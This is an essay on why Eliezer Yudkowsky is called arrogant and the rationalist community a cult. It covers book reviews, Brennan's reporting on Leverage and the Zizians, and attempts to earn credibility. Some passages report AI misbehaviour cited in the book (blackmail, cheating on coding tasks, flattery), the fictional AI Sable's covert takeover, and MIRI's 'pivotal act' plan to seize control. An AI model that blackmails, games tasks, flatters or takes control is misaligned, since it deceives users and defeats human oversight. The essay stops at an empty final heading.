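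One of the arguments in the dialogue counts against Yudkowsky's own near-certainty about extinction. Pat makes a second estimate by multiplying the chances of what has to go right: 80 per cent that the author stays enthusiastic, 50 that he writes fast enough, 25 that he can put the story in his head on paper, and 50 that he learns as he goes. The result is 5 per cent. The younger Yudkowsky calls the method a rhetorical trick, saying that the factors depend on one another and that a project can succeed by more than one route. He complains that in Pat's universe "nobody ever tries harder or repairs something after it goes wrong".

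Kraus makes nearly the same complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's long story about an AI called Sable, the company that built it does no real safety testing. Intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its attacks, and nobody suspects an AI when a terrible plague breaks out. Kraus thinks people would notice and respond. Suppose a reader sees three separate ways for humanity to survive: alignment turns out to be easy, a hostile AI fails to take over, or early accidents frighten governments into action. If she gives each a 5 per cent chance and treats them as independent, the chance that at least one works is

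1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 per cent

To bring the total down to 0.5 per cent, she would have to give each about 1 chance in 600. Yudkowsky can answer that these hopes aren't independent, since a superintelligence that nobody understands would defeat all of them at once. He may be right, but then his case depends almost entirely on a sharp break between AI that people can still correct and AI that they can't. Kraus and Collier both think the book does too little to show there will be one.

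### People with credentials hear it too

The lack of a licence doesn't explain the whole reaction, because people with one face it too. Richard Dawkins was a professor at Oxford, and critics have long called him arrogant for the way he writes about religion. Philip Ball reproached Geoffrey Hinton, who has a Turing Award, for pronouncing on whether machines are aware. Yudkowsky could reply that neither man has a licence for the subject in question, and that people often resent experts who speak outside their field, in which case his theory would cover professors as well as dropouts.

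The idea that people seem arrogant when they reach above their station fits less well with complaints about people at the top of their own hierarchy. Watkins calls Sam Altman a fraud and describes the investor Peter Thiel as play-acting a supervillain, but nobody would accuse either man of reaching above his station in the technology business. Yudkowsky has also applied the word "arrogant" to people above him. In *Inadequate Equilibria* he recalls that he once found his parents arrogant because they had failed to answer a religious question when they were young and assumed nobody else ever would.

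People seem to use "arrogant" for two different complaints. One is that a person lacks the standing to attempt something, which is Pat and Maude's objection, and a degree would help to answer it. The other is that a person treats his own view as final, which is usually what people mean when they call a billionaire or a parent arrogant. A degree doesn't answer that complaint and may make it worse. The comparison with alchemists and the 99.5 per cent figure would probably draw the second complaint no matter who made them.

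Some evidence still favours Yudkowsky's theory. Yann LeCun puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 0.01 per cent, which means odds of more than 9,999 to 1 against. Measured by odds, he is about fifty times more confident than Yudkowsky was with Roose. A listener who finds 99.5 per cent arrogant and 0.01 per cent reassuring is therefore reacting to something besides confidence. It may be LeCun's prize, or it may be that most predicted disasters don't happen, so people reasonably ask for more evidence from someone who is sure of a disaster than from someone who is sure that life will go on. An astronomer can be 99.99 per cent sure that no large asteroid will hit the earth this year without seeming arrogant, but her confidence is based on a count of asteroids, and LeCun has no comparable record of superintelligences.

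People with academic credentials also worry about when, if ever, they may act as if they know better than the leading experts. Aaronson, a computer scientist with an established academic career, writes that he has been as obsessed with this question as Yudkowsky has.

### What the reviewers objected to

The reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offer a partial test, because they show what critics objected to when they had a whole book to judge. Four substantial critiques appeared between September and December 2025, and none bases its criticism on Yudkowsky's lack of a degree.

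Watkins comes closest. He writes that Yudkowsky "is not a serious person", mocks his account of his clever childhood, and lists the people who admire him as a mark against him. Watkins treats Altman's remark about a Nobel Peace Prize as a sign that the wrong people like Yudkowsky, though a sympathetic reader might take it as a kind of credential. He thinks the book is really about Yudkowsky's fear of death. Near the end he writes, "I can't tell you if AI will one day kill us all". *Hero Licensing* describes this behaviour, in which a critic judges the man and leaves the claim alone. But Watkins bases his judgement on Yudkowsky's writing, friends and preoccupations, and a doctorate would hardly have changed it.

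Collier's complaint about the book's manner is part of her complaint about its argument. She calls the book only "marginally less condescending" than the authors' earlier work. Her main objection is that its case for doom depends on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, which she says gets two sentences in the introduction and no defence. Yudkowsky responded that his argument doesn't need the leap, and she disagrees. She also objects that the authors now cite the fact that engineers "grow" AI systems as a reason to expect alien goals. Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write such systems by hand. The conclusion may never have depended on how AI systems are made, as the authors would say, but then it is odd to spend a chapter on how they are made.

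Collier notices the tone most in the fifth chapter. The authors write that a superintelligence wouldn't happen to keep people alive, say that they could end the chapter there, and explain that they have found this hard for people to accept. Collier comments that they "visibly resent being called on to defend it". She grants that they go on to answer objections, and thinks some of the answers are good, but it bothers her that they could have given every one of them in 2008. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a fellow rationalist found her review disappointing, but welcomed the arguments that other critics had started over details such as scaling laws and the speed of neurons.

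The harshest attack on the argument is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). They founded Mechanize, and they say critics tell them the company's work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. Barnett had also earlier disputed Yudkowsky's account of the Bank of Japan. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by existing AI systems, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery, and say that these fit their theory that AI develops alien drives. Barnett and colleagues' central objection is that all six are familiar human vices, so they fit a theory of human-like drives better.

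They also dispute the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns in its lifetime. Training adjusts every number in an AI system directly, so the critics expect a much closer link between what engineers train for and what they get. They conclude that the pair's method is closer to theology than to science, because it reasons about imaginary, all-powerful beings and no test could show it to be wrong. Even so, they say that dismissing the pair simply as religious leaders would be unfair, and that they have tried to give the arguments a fair hearing.

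Kraus also objects to the argument, but more mildly, and ends by warning sceptics not to declare victory either. Several shorter or more mixed reviews complain about the prose. The newsletter Transformer says the book should be a wake-up call but calls it "such a chore to read". The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) complains of "third-rate sci-fi" and weak analysis.

| Review | Main objection | Treatment of the authors |
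|---|---|---|
| Watkins | The author | Calls Yudkowsky unserious and compares him unfavourably with the philosopher Simone Weil |
| Collier | The argument | Finds them condescending, but calls Yudkowsky the founder of the field |
| Kraus | The argument | Thinks them too certain |
| Barnett and colleagues | The argument | Refuse to dismiss them as religious leaders |
| The Spectator | The writing and the analysis | Gives Yudkowsky a hearing because of his influence |
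| Transformer | The writing | Compares Yudkowsky to a figure from Greek tragedy |

Newspapers seem to want credentials for Yudkowsky, and sometimes they supply them themselves. The Spectator says that people can safely ignore most of those who scream that the sky is falling, but that Yudkowsky is different, and cites his part in the beginnings of DeepMind and OpenAI. The Las Vegas paper introduces him as a "philosopher and computer scientist". By contrast, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* sets aside the author and the cultural moment at once, arguing that when a book says we are all going to die, only its truth matters.

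A writer's reputation can also raise expectations that a book fails to meet. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the reviewer writes that he expected Yudkowsky, after twenty years in the field, to explain clearly why experts worry, but that the book did not do so.

We can't learn much about the accountant from these reviews. Reviewers have agreed to read the whole book, and most of the critics who addressed its argument already knew the subject. Someone who saw the title in a shop, looked up the author and put the book back would fit Yudkowsky's theory better than any of these reviewers, but she wouldn't have written a review.

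### Confidence that nobody can check

Whether 99.5 per cent confidence is arrogant depends on how often a person is right when he is that sure. Yudkowsky partly answers this in the dialogue, where his character says he once took a test of ten factual questions, giving for each a range he was 90 per cent sure contained the answer. He says only one answer fell outside its range, which is what a perfectly calibrated person should expect. He also cites a study by the psychologists Stanovich and West, in which 88 per cent of participants were systematically overconfident, and says he only has to do as well as the other 12 per cent.

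Ten questions are a weak test, however. A calibrated person would miss exactly one about 39 per cent of the time, while an overconfident person whose ranges contained the answer only 70 per cent of the time would do so about 12 per cent of the time. The result is about 3.2 times as likely from the calibrated person. If an outsider thinks there is a 12 per cent chance that the character is calibrated, and assumes he is otherwise like the overconfident person, the result should raise her estimate to about 30 per cent. The character had practised more than the people in the study, which should raise it further. But the test was on ordinary facts, and good judgement about those may not carry over to machines that nobody has built.

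In a sense, overconfidence about AI has to be common. If half the people in a room are 90 per cent sure that the danger is remote and the other half are 90 per cent sure that it isn't, half of them are wrong and the room as a whole is far too confident. Listeners notice overconfidence more easily in speakers they disagree with. At a single talk, a listener can't check how often the speaker's confidence has been justified, so she has only his tone to go on and may take his certainty as a sign of either competence or conceit.

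### The dispute among allies

People who want the warning heard disagree about whether a forceful manner helps. Alexander describes two camps. Incrementalists think a cautious message preserves good relations with universities, companies and governments, which prefer to deal with "normal clean-shaven interlocutors". MIRI thinks the public is sick of messages polished by focus groups and might rise up against AI if someone stated the case clearly. Alexander notes that each camp sincerely holds its view and also happens to think its own style is better public relations.

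MIRI can point to some successes. The book reached the best-seller list and convinced a member of Congress, and Soares's blunt talk at Harvard left most of the newcomers in the survey more worried. But these successes were with people who were willing to listen, so they don't show how many others the same bluntness put off, or whether a milder version would have persuaded as many.

Holly Elmore has a Harvard doctorate in evolutionary biology and runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt in AI development, so she agrees with Yudkowsky about the danger. But in an interview with Liron Shapira on his podcast *Doom Debates*, recorded after Jacob Coxon's resignation, she says that Yudkowsky's public conduct alienates people the campaign needs and makes it harder for her to do AI safety work in public.

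Her other charge is more serious than the one about tone. MIRI once hoped its own small team would build a powerful AI and use it for a "pivotal act", a single decisive step to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Elmore calls this a plan for a coup and says Yudkowsky has never reflected on whether it was acceptable to "usurp the entire world" without asking the people in it. Shapira replies that Yudkowsky's idea of what the AI should aim for already took humanity's wishes into account, and that he would probably have involved more people as he got closer. Elmore sees a lot of evidence that he wouldn't have. People make this kind of complaint about the powerful, and it doesn't depend on whether Yudkowsky finished school.

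Shapira, who volunteers for Elmore's organisation, thinks critics ask too much of the man who laid the foundations of the movement, and that allies who attack him are hurting their own side. She and Elmore have some first-hand evidence from lobbying Congress. Shapira recalls that a senior congressional staffer ruled out a treaty and joked about "face huggers". A couple of weeks later, after Coxon's posts, staff were asking how much money the US AI Safety Institute should get. Elmore's volunteers met congressional offices about four days after the posts and found them far more receptive.

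Yudkowsky's manner hadn't changed in those weeks, so it can't have been the only thing keeping the offices away. Elmore could answer that they might have listened sooner if the movement's founder had been less abrasive. But she compares the shift to water that absorbs heat for a long time before it boils, and if she is right, Yudkowsky helped bring it about.

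## Why the rationalist community is called a cult

Someone who finds Yudkowsky arrogant may still think his readers are ordinary people, but if she decides they are a cult, she has a reason to ignore them all. Critics who use the word usually point to four things. The community has a founder, and members send newcomers to read his Sequences. It has a private vocabulary. It has a prophecy that a mind greater than any human's will arrive and either make people immortal or kill them all. And some of its most committed members live and work together in the San Francisco Bay Area, in group houses, small nonprofits and AI companies.

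The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking guesses that people associate five to ten traits with cults and start to call a group "cult-y" once it has three or four. He thinks the rationalists obviously have one of these traits, strongly held beliefs that differ from those of the surrounding society. A group can have several such traits without harming anyone, so the label alone is weak evidence of how it treats its members.

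### Six warning signs

Scholars disagree on how to define a cult, and many prefer a term such as "high-control group", which emphasizes how a group controls its members. The sociologist Eileen Barker, who has studied new religious movements for decades, lists six warning signs. The table shows how they apply to the community at large and to three groups that grew out of it.

Most of what outsiders know about life in those groups comes from Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), an investigation for the magazine Asterisk. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival, led by Brent Dill, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist. Leverage Research was an independent organisation that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists whom the authorities link to six violent deaths.

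| Barker's warning sign | The community at large | The breakaway groups |
|---|---|---|
| It separates itself from society | Partly. Some members share houses and employers, but anyone can read and post on LessWrong | Leverage researchers lived together and mostly socialised and dated within the group. Zizians tend to drop their old friends |
| Members depend on it more and more for their view of reality | Partly. Some defer to Yudkowsky about extinction, but others dispute his views in public | Leverage researchers came to believe in demons |
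| Other people make members' important decisions | Little sign of it | Dill had a lot of control over his followers. Leverage supplied work, housing and therapy |
| It draws sharp lines between "us" and "them" that nobody may question | Partly. Most members treat religious belief as a settled error, but they argue about much else | Dill taught his followers to see selfish motives in outsiders |
| Leaders claim divine authority | No | No god, but Dill supposedly had the deepest insight into the group's system |
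| It pursues one goal single-mindedly | Yes, among those who work to prevent extinction | Yes, though the goals were often vague |

Only the last sign clearly fits the community at large, and it would also fit a cancer charity. The breakaway groups fit most of the list, but in different ways. Former Leverage researchers told Brennan that there was no single wrongdoer and that in the worst teams everyone was both victim and perpetrator, so someone looking only for a domineering leader would have missed Leverage.

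Yudkowsky is also a poor fit for the role of cult leader. Brennan thinks his essays supply the raw material for a cult, but that he shows little interest in running one. He has stayed out of community-building, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and discourages members from isolating themselves.

### Yudkowsky's warnings

Yudkowsky wrote about the danger of groups becoming cults in December 2007, the month he published *Argument Screens Off Authority*. *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* starts from a press report alleging that Wikipedia's top administrators had a secret mailing list and had banned a productive editor because one of them decided that anyone so productive must be a spy. Yudkowsky thinks any group with an unusual goal drifts towards hostility to outsiders and worship of its own cause unless it constantly works against the drift, just as a cool house warms up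 when the air conditioning stops. He therefore saw no need to look for a flaw in the idea of a free encyclopedia. He also thinks calling the cause "rationality" gives no protection, and mentions the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, who went "semicultish" although their slogans were reason and objective reality.

A commenter doubted Yudkowsky's comparison with heat, since it would be strictly true only if there were more ways for a group to be cultish than to be sane. Yudkowsky gives examples but doesn't count the ways. Brennan finds the community as a whole "remarkably functional", with more mutual support and summer barbecues than mind control, so at least one large group with an unusual goal has avoided becoming a cult for years.

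The second essay, *Cultish Countercultishness*, is about people who nervously ask Yudkowsky, "This isn't a cult, is it?" He thinks the question is a bad one, because groups don't divide into cults and non-cults the way animals divide into cats and dogs. Cult checklists include items, such as a hierarchical structure, that also apply to political parties and companies. He also argues that a member who has decided his group isn't a cult will stop watching for signs that it is becoming one.

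He suspects that people ask the question more from fear of seeming odd than from fear of being wrong. They ask it about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, but not about party rallies, where loyalty distorts judgement just as badly. They also asked him the question much more often when he talked about powerful AI than when he taught probability, although he considers advice on how to think inherently dangerous. The same fear of standing out keeps people from joining strange groups and stops members from leaving.

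He says nobody should join a group that deprives members of sleep or threatens to beat dissenters, whatever it is called. For less obvious cases, he tells readers to look at the group's reasoning and decide for themselves. This repeats the library writer's request and has the same weakness. The accountant may not be able to judge the reasoning, and a member who learned from the Sequences what good reasoning looks like is judging the group by its own standards.

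### What the breakaway groups had in common

Brennan's findings are easier for an outsider to use, because they concern how people spend their days. Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with various groups around the community, along with others who remembered its early years. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included Brennan's exes, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. These ties probably led people to speak more frankly, though a stranger might have been harder on them.

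Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that a dangerous group's beliefs themselves did the damage, whereas many academics treat such beliefs as a cover for control through threats, isolation or lack of sleep. Members of Leverage practised "belief reporting", which meant resolving to tell the truth and then saying what they "really" believed. Someone briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship. Researchers there then came to think that mental processes could spread from one person to another through subconscious signals, and called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Later, members had to work around colleagues' belief in magic even to decide whose turn it was to buy groceries, and rival factions fought one another with occult rituals.

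Dill taught that people do everything for hidden selfish reasons, and he explained away every good act by an outsider. One former member thought this teaching did more harm than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust anyone again.

When Brennan asked what daily life had been like, people from the bad groups described endless talk about psychology and one another. One remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signaled future selfishness. People from Benton House, the first rationalist group house, remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and playing games that tested their calibration. Similarly, at Leverage, a team launching a cryptocurrency stayed saner than the teams that spent their days "debugging" each other's minds. Outside tasks can fail visibly, which corrects people's beliefs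 in a way that talking about feelings can't.

Isolation made it easier for bad beliefs to persist. Leverage's teams kept their research secret even from one another, so the healthier teams couldn't see what was happening in the others. When a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill asked several other followers about it and sent the one who took his side to talk to the objector, who didn't hear from the rest. Even if each of four followers would defend him only 30 per cent of the time, he could find a defender about 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴).

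Brennan partly blames the Sequences' apparent promise that readers can learn an art of thinking that will solve their problems and place them among the few who shape humanity's future. The promise isn't true, and it appeals most to people in serious trouble, such as the unemployed, the mentally ill or transgender people whose families have cut them off. The belief that AI will soon kill everyone also makes ordinary jobs seem pointless, but most people lack the skills to work on AI safety, so some join any project that claims to help.

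Several interviewees also blamed consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its results. Dill persuaded some people that he would achieve extraordinary things once his depression lifted, and that almost any sacrifice to cure it was therefore worthwhile.

One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, just more interesting to read about. Brennan leaves this open, and the interviews aren't enough to settle it. Perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs have come out of the community, and some of those seem to have done no harm. Six would be 10 per cent of the close-knit houses and projects the community has produced if the total is 60, but 1 per cent if it is 600. Nobody has counted either the strange groups or the total, and there are no matching counts for churches or start-ups.

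### The Zizian prosecutions

Brennan is least certain about the Zizians, because the group has no former members to interview. Outsiders named the group after Jack "Ziz" LaSota, a transgender woman whom the authorities call its apparent leader. The people called Zizians don't use the name, and they don't accept that they have a leader. WTOP's *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) and The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* describe the accusations as of early 2026.

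| Who died | What the authorities allege | Where the case stood |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the group, California, 2022 | Members attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, and one of them died | Two members awaited trial |
| Richard and Rita Zajko, Pennsylvania, 2022 | Someone shot them, and their daughter Michelle is a person of interest | Prosecutors had charged none of the jailed members with the killings |
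| Curtis Lind, California, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder killed him | Snyder awaited trial |
| David Maland, a border agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member, Vermont, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut opened fire at a traffic stop, and an agent shot Bauckholt | Youngblut had pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors sought the death penalty |

By February 2026 seven members were in jail, but none had gone to trial, so no jury had decided who was responsible for any of the deaths.

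The two sides in Vermont disagree about how the shooting began. Prosecutors say that agents stopped the car because a database wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired, and that Youngblut got out and fired without warning. NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) reports the defence's claim that agents already knew the visa was valid and decided, more than half an hour into the stop, to remove the pair by force on suspicion of "alien smuggling". The defence says the shots came after that decision. If so, the agents' account is unreliable on an important point, but the filing doesn't settle who fired first. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, describes a hearing on 28 September, the first in more than a year, at which the judge complained that the government was handing over evidence too slowly and called the lawyers back for 23 November.

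LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank face drug, gun and trespassing charges in Maryland, where a landowner found them living in box trucks in February 2025. The court postponed their trial from February 2026 to June. LaSota also faces a federal gun charge. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported in November that LaSota would represent herself.

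Brennan has no doubt that the Zizians' violence was motivated by an obscure version of decision theory, the study of which choices are rational. For years before the violence, they had argued for this version, under which they should always escalate when threatened. The policy is meant to deter threats, since nobody will threaten a person who is certain to fight back, but it deters only people who know about it. Suppose a debt collector gains 10 dollars if his threat works and loses 1,000 if the debtor attacks him. He should hold back if he thinks an attack is more than about 1 per cent likely. A collector who has never heard of the theory will think an attack much less likely than that and make the threat. The debtor must then either abandon the policy or carry out a disastrous attack, even though the policy has failed to deter the threat.

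The group had little to do with the rest of the community by the time people died. Members tended to vanish from the internet for months, and the British writer Ian Leslie says in his newsletter, The Ruffian, that most rationalists are appalled by them. Leslie also writes that Snyder read LaSota's blog but never met her. If Snyder did kill Lind, control by a leader is an unlikely explanation, and the ideas he had read are a more likely one.

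### Whether the norm is to blame

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew Zizians and people at Leverage, connects such cases to the community's distrust of experts. Rationalists think society is badly wrong about some important things, including AI, and conclude they should work things out themselves. She says some of them "aren't actually smart enough to form very good conclusions". Others realise this and look for someone who is, so they "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities".

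Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on whatever follows from a belief, and "agency", a willingness to pursue goals by unusual means. Both make it riskier to discount what other people think. A person who reaches a terrible conclusion would normally hesitate because experts, friends and the law are all against it. Someone who has learned to discount their views, and to admire those who act anyway, has less reason to hesitate.

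Doubts about his own reasoning might still stop him. If a conclusion depends on ten steps and he has a 90 per cent chance of being right about each, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. But a consequentialist weighs that chance against what is at stake. If an act would save humanity provided the argument is right, even a 1 per cent chance seems to justify it, however cruel the act. Brennan therefore tells readers to be especially suspicious of long, abstract arguments that end by permitting harm or by declaring that nothing else matters. Brennan also wants rationalists to talk more about "ethical injunctions", things a person shouldn't do even with a really good argument for doing them. Accepting these rules means giving up part of the community's norm, because no argument can overturn them.

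Yudkowsky and Soares's case for AI doom is also a long argument for a conclusion of overwhelming importance, so a listener who follows Brennan's advice should trust it less. But the remedy in their book is an international treaty. That would require many governments to agree, which would give other people plenty of chances to stop a mistake.

Defenders of the norm think it protects people, because a leader whose followers expect reasons can lose an argument, and one who claims special insight has to show it. Garfinkel's attack on Yudkowsky's record appeared on a forum where many of Yudkowsky's admirers read it, and several days of argument followed. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches rationalist techniques at workshops, tests new ones on outside volunteers for about an hour each and keeps those that seem to leave people better off. Brennan thinks this testing is part of why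 the center never became another Leverage.

Readers debated this in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2007 essay. One suggested that a group campaigning for rationality has publicly accepted a standard critics can hold it to. Another replied that the group can redefine "rationality" to exclude the critic's methods. The first reader had already wondered whether learning about bias makes people more honest or just better at rationalising.

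Brennan's evidence suggests that criticism protects people only while they can hear it. Criticism was available on LessWrong throughout, but Leverage's researchers no longer saw many outsiders, and the Zizians had disappeared from view. The habit of demanding reasons even added to the Leverage researchers' isolation, because those who went to rationalist parties had to justify their employer and so went to fewer of them. Brennan advises friends of people in such groups to have normal conversations with them and not make them defend the group.

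The norm may attract such people more than it changes them. Someone who already distrusts authority and wants to know what others don't may join the community for that reason, and might otherwise have joined a worse group.

### Salvation by machine

Some critics worry more about the influence of the community's ideas than about its group houses. Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* begins with Yudkowsky, his hopes of perfect health and immortality, and his fear of extinction if AI goes wrong. In a 2025 review of the book for Lawfare, the political scientist Henry Farrell compares believers in artificial general intelligence to the alchemists who persuaded the Emperor Rudolf II to squander his realm's money on a search for the Philosopher's Stone.

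In Farrell's account of Becker's book, rationalists, effective altruists and followers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil have built an "ideology of technological salvation", which holds that if engineers can align AI and avoid the apocalypse, technology will take care of everything else. Becker thinks the limits of the physical world make this impossible, and that the dream lets people avoid hard political problems. Farrell adds that governments have listened, and he believes the Biden administration bet national security on artificial general intelligence being close.

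Yudkowsky and Soares also call their opponents alchemists, and the comparison proves equally little whichever side makes it. Physicists have since turned other metals into gold in particle accelerators, at enormous cost, so a centuries-old wish can still come true in part. Becker's objection from physical limits is a real argument, but it applies mainly to immortality and the settlement of other galaxies, and a machine could kill everyone on Earth without achieving either.

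Wishful thinking also explains the community's hopes better than its fears. Farrell notes that Yudkowsky and others grew more pessimistic over time, which isn't what people do when they believe whatever comforts them. But predictions of disaster can be appealing too. One of Brennan's interviewees said the Zizians' story was one "in which they matter". People who think they are among the few who can see a disaster coming may be reluctant to find out that they are wrong.

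### If the charge is true

In *Cultish Countercultishness*, Yudkowsky writes that "cultishness is a characteristic of groups more than hypotheses". On that view, someone who wants to know whether AI will kill everyone should examine the idea and ignore its followers. He is mostly right, because a group that expects the end of the world is likely to become intense and inward-looking whether or not the end is coming. Suppose such a group has a 50 per cent chance of turning cultish if its prophecy is true and a 60 per cent chance if it is false. A listener who thought the prophecy 10 per cent likely should lower that estimate to about 8.5 per cent on learning that the group has turned cultish.

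The cult charge damages the members' testimony more than their arguments, because if people would have kept a belief whatever the evidence, their agreement counts as only one opinion. The charge also gives a reader reason to distrust the members' choice of facts in their arguments, since people in a closed group hear few objections. The reader can correct for that by reading critics who have never belonged to the community.

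## How these writers have tried to win public trust

Self-taught writers on AI risk have known for years that people ask who they are before considering their arguments. They and their allies have responded in two ways. One is to gain credentials by publishing in academic venues or finding eminent people to vouch for them. The other is to take their arguments directly to the public in plain language.

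### Chapters and journals

Yudkowsky got into academic print largely through Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who spent much of his career at Oxford. Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which has two chapters by Yudkowsky, one on the biases that distort people's judgement of disasters and one on AI. The two then co-wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI for *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Both times, however, Bostrom already took Yudkowsky's worry about AI seriously. Editors also usually invite contributors to a collection, whereas a journal sends each paper to referees who may dislike its conclusion.

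In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who became head of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) later that year, wrote on LessWrong about how the institute could publish in mainstream journals. Much of his advice concerned presentation. He advised authors to use the field's terms instead of the community's, cite the work that referees know, and connect their idea to a debate that specialists are already having. This would let specialists judge the idea without first learning the community's vocabulary.

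Journals are slow, though, and a paper may reach only a few hundred specialists, while an essay on LessWrong can reach thousands of people in a day. Yudkowsky went on writing mostly for the web. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which drew on Yudkowsky's work, probably did more than any of the institute's papers to get academics to consider the case. Ball, in Prospect, still singles it out among the early warnings. Bostrom could reach readers who would never have opened the Sequences, partly because he held a post at Oxford.

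### A charity evaluator's questions

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why he wouldn't recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. His job was to advise donors who couldn't investigate charities themselves, so he had to judge whether the institute deserved their trust.

He first criticized the institute's argument. He thought even an AI with carefully chosen "friendly" goals would be extremely dangerous, because a small mistake in the goals might be fatal. He also thought the institute had neglected "tool AI", software that, like a route planner, works out a plan and shows it to a person without acting on it. He said the institute's story of disaster depended on many specific things all being true.

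He also saw few impressive endorsements and little sign that the staff tested their ideas against real-world results. They seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he found no good evidence for this. If they had learned to think better than others, he would have expected them to have achieved more.

The post became one of the most popular LessWrong had ever had, although rationalists might have treated its second half as an irrelevant attack on the speaker. Yudkowsky replied that tool AI was less safe than it sounded, since a person couldn't check a plan that took a superhuman mind to devise. Muehlhauser, answering for the institute, accepted much of the criticism of how it had been run and pointed to recent improvements.

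Karnofsky later changed his mind about the danger. By 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that had made AI risk one of its priorities. To decide whether to fund MIRI, the foundation asked outside academics to review several of MIRI's recent technical papers, and its own technical advisers read them too.

The foundation gave MIRI $500,000 even though it concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its research agenda. It also judged, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risk from AI compared with other work it might support. It likened the papers to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

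The next year it gave 3.75 million dollars over three years, partly because a highly regarded machine learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's paper on logical induction very favourably. Logical induction is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

This is the most informative of the attempts to earn credentials, because people able to follow the papers judged them directly, some favorably and some not. But such a credential covers little. The reviewers could say whether a theorem was interesting, but they had much less basis for judging whether it would help prevent a catastrophe, and they didn't assess how likely a catastrophe was. Probably few of the people who bought the 2025 book knew that the reviews existed.

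### The names on the book

The endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were aimed at those buyers. The table lists some of the endorsers and the part of the argument each is best placed to judge.

| Kind of endorser | Examples | What they are best placed to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Former security officials | Jon Wolfsthal and Fiona Hill, both once on the US National Security Council staff; Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center | Whether governments could contain such a threat, and whether a treaty is realistic |
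| Economist | Ben Bernanke, a Nobel laureate and former head of the US central bank | How institutions behave in a crisis |
| Scientist in another field | George Church, a Harvard geneticist | Whether a hostile AI could use biology as a weapon |
| Computer scientists | Bart Selman, an AI professor at Cornell; Bruce Schneier, a security specialist | How computer systems fail |
| Entertainers | Stephen Fry and Mark Ruffalo | Whether the book is worth a general reader's time |

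Security officials were a sensible choice of endorsers because the last steps of the argument concern conflict and treaties. But few of the endorsers train large AI systems, so they add little support to the claim that training produces alien goals. Some also endorsed less than the title claims. Shanahan, for example, wrote that he was sceptical that the present course of AI development would lead to extinction, though he thought the authors' proposals deserved serious consideration.

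Publishers don't print on the cover who declined to endorse a book or how many people they asked. Suppose an eminent reader would endorse a sound book 30 per cent of the time and an unsound one 10 per cent of the time. A publisher that asked 50 such readers would get at least eight endorsements about 99 per cent of the time for a sound book and 12 per cent of the time for an unsound one, so eight or more endorsements would favour the book by about eight to one. A publisher that asked 200 would almost certainly get at least eight either way, so the buyer would learn almost nothing from the endorsements.

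### The charge of inconsistency

If the writer at the library tells the accountant that his lack of a degree doesn't matter, and then sells her a book with praise from a Nobel laureate, she can fairly ask why the laureate's prizes matter.

He can reply that the endorsements are for people who can't check the argument and have to rely on something else. Anyone who can follow every step should ignore them. This fits Yudkowsky's 2007 model, in which an expert's belief is evidence for anyone who can't see the reasons behind it. It conflicts only with the slogan and with the habit of treating a question about qualifications as a mistake in reasoning.

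But if Bernanke's praise is evidence the accountant can use, he must also accept that Yann LeCun's scepticism is, and so is the finding that the typical researcher surveyed in 2023 put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent. A writer who shows her only the favourable credentials uses her reliance on experts while hiding what most of them think. He could avoid this by telling her about both the praise and the disagreement, then explaining why he thinks the majority is wrong.

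### The argument in plain words

Yudkowsky and Soares used a second strategy, which needs no endorsers. They wrote a fairly short book with few technical terms and put longer answers to objections online, so a reader who gets stuck on one step can look it up without reading the Sequences. This partly solves these writers' persistent problem with length, but readers have to know which objection they want answered.

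The book became a bestseller but didn't keep the subject in the news for long. On 24 March, six months after the book came out, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced Soares as a podcast guest by recalling the years when experts signed open letters and warned of extinction. It said that people had since moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. One podcast introduction is thin evidence of the public mood, and hosts like to present their guests as lone voices, but this one fits the low rank that voters gave AI until that September.

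### The message test

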